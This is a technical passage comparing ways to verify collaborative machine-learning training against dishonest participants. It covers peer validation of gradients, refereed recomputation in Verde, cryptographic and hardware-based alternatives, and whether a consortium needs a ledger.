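*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for groups that pool their computers to train on public data, without a central server or a ledger. Because the data is public, any participant can repeat another's work.

1. Each participant computes a gradient on examples chosen by a public random number. It cuts the gradient into as many pieces as there are participants, and broadcasts a signed hash of each piece.
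2. Each participant collects the matching piece from all the others. It combines them with a rule that limits the pull of distant values, broadcasts a hash of the result, and sends the result to everyone.
3. The participants jointly generate a random number that none of them could predict. They use it to test the combined pieces and to choose one or more validators.
4. Each validator skips the next gradient computation of its own and instead recomputes another participant's last gradient. If the hashes don't match, it makes an accusation.
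5. Everyone then repeats the disputed calculation. The group bans the accused if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false.

The test of the combined pieces relies on differences from a correct average adding up to zero. If three participants send 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3 and the differences are −2, −1 and 3. If the participant responsible for that piece reports 2 instead, the differences are −1, 0 and 4, which add up to 3. For a piece with many weights, each participant first shortens differences above a limit, in line with the aggregation rule, then multiplies its differences by a random vector and publishes only the total. A cheat can't tailor its error to the vector, because it has to commit to its result before anyone knows the vector.

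The method requires fewer than half of the participants to be malicious. In one test, seven of 16 participants behaved well for 1,000 steps and then attacked together. With one validator per step, an honest validator has about a 3.75% chance (1/16 × 9/15) of checking a given attacker at each step, so an attacker would last about 27 steps on average. The group usually banned all seven within 150 steps, and the model recovered. Defending against one of the attacks, which kept malicious gradients within the normal spread, required two validators, which used an eighth of the group's computing power.

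Gorbunov and colleagues also have a blunt rule for missing messages. If one participant says that another has failed to send a message, the group removes both. Each removal takes out at most one honest participant and at least one malicious one. If a group of 16 with seven attackers loses one of each, six attackers remain among 14, so the malicious share falls slightly. Volunteers may accept this rule, but a hospital consortium could hardly expel an honest member every time a dishonest one stopped answering.

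Traffic is low because nobody has to receive all the gradients. With 20 participants and 100 million weights, each would send and receive about 0.8 gigabytes per step, whereas a replica that recomputes the average receives 8 gigabytes. However, a false gradient can affect the model before a validator finds it. Hospitals also couldn't use the method as it stands, because a validator would need C's scans to recompute C's gradient.

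### Settling a disagreement with one honest server

Arun and colleagues built the reproducible arithmetic software mentioned earlier for a procedure called Verde. A client gives the same training job to two or more providers. If their results match, the client accepts. If they differ, a referee with little computing power, who may be the client itself, finds out which provider is wrong.

The referee first looks for the training step where the two runs diverge. Each provider sends hashes of its saved states, and the referee finds the first pair that differ. The providers rerun the stretch before that point, saving states more often, until the disagreement is narrowed to a single step. They then send hashes for every operation within that step. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and, if both started from the same inputs, performs that operation itself.

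The same idea works for an average. Suppose two servers add up the hospitals' contributions of 0.16, 0.54 and 1.26. One reports the running totals 0.16, 0.70 and 1.96, and the other reports 0.16, 0.70 and 1.75. The referee only has to add 0.70 and 1.26 to know which server is wrong. In a training job with thousands of steps, the referee still repeats only one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If the providers save 20 states at each stage, they repeat less than 6% of the training during a dispute.

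The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest. If all of them lie in the same way, nobody raises a dispute. If they lie in different ways, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the false result from the one that remains. Training takes at least twice as much work, plus the overhead of reproducible arithmetic. Arun and colleagues compare this with cryptographic proofs of training, which take at least 10,000 times as much work as the training itself.

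Verde needs only one honest provider, while PBFT needs more than two thirds of its replicas to be honest. Verde can tolerate more dishonesty because it assumes that everyone trusts a referee and that all the providers start from the same data and program. If the referee counts silence as defeat, a slow but honest provider can lose to a dishonest one. PBFT has no referee, and a slow network can't make it accept conflicting results.

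### How the methods compare

| Method | What the result depends on | What it detects | Proof of who cheated | If the server stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT with recomputation | At most $t$ of $3t + 1$ replicas being faulty | False averages, before they take effect | Yes, if replicas sign their messages and keep the updates | Another replica takes over | Sending every update to every replica |
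| Zero-knowledge proofs | The cryptography and the bulletin board | False filtering, false averages and omissions | Yes, if the server signs its proof | Training stops | Minutes of computing and large commitments |
| Homomorphic authenticators | The set-up, the public keys and an agreed list of participants | False sums | No, because a participant could have caused the failure | Training stops | A few seconds per participant |
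| Trusted hardware, as in Voltran | The manufacturer, the committee and the chain | The wrong program, but not a broken processor | Only which key signed the result | The committee assigns another machine | Special processors and slower aggregation |
| Public log with witnesses | Enough honest witnesses | Altered or conflicting records, but not false averages | Yes, for conflicting records | Recording stops | Very little |
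| Peer checking | More than half of the participants being honest, and shared data | False gradients and averages, sometimes after several steps | Yes, by repeating the work | There is no central server | Part of the group's computing power |
| Refereed recomputation | One honest provider and a trusted referee | Any difference between results | Yes, by repeating one operation | Another provider may have the result | At least twice the computing |

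The best way to check the calculation depends mostly on who may see the updates. If the hospitals are willing to show them to each other, recomputing the average is the simplest method and takes seconds. If they want to hide the updates from everyone and don't need a filter, authenticators with masks add the least overhead. Trusted hardware has the clearest advantage when the updates must be hidden and a filter such as Krum is used, provided the members trust the manufacturer. Zero-knowledge proofs suit a narrower case, in which the members trust the server with their data but not with the calculation, and outsiders must be able to check it.

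### Which job is left for a ledger

None of these methods needs a vote to establish the average of a given set of updates, because the average has only one correct value. But no proof can settle whether C's update met the deadline. Honest replicas may disagree about that, so someone has to decide.

The alternatives leave the choice of inputs to someone else. Lesaignoux and colleagues assume a board with a final set of inputs, and Bottoni and colleagues assume that everyone knows who took part. In Voltran, a committee draws up the list of participants, and in Verde, the client supplies the data. With a ledger, the replicas can make this choice without giving any one party control over it. They vote on the list of updates and the hash of the finished model, and leave the calculation to a single server that others can check. The vote adds almost no overhead, even for a very large model, because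 it covers only hashes.

A public log with witnesses could also hold the list and would be simpler to run. But if the log's operator ignores C's entry, C can't prove that it sent one. A PBFT group would replace a leader that ignored an entry, and it can also appoint a new server if the old one stops. The participants then send their updates to the new server, and the hashes on the ledger show whether anyone has changed theirs in the meantime.

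A consortium therefore has a good reason to run a ledger if its members don't trust any single operator to accept everyone's entries and stay online. If they do trust one operator to do this, and can tolerate a pause when it fails, a log and a few witnesses should be enough.
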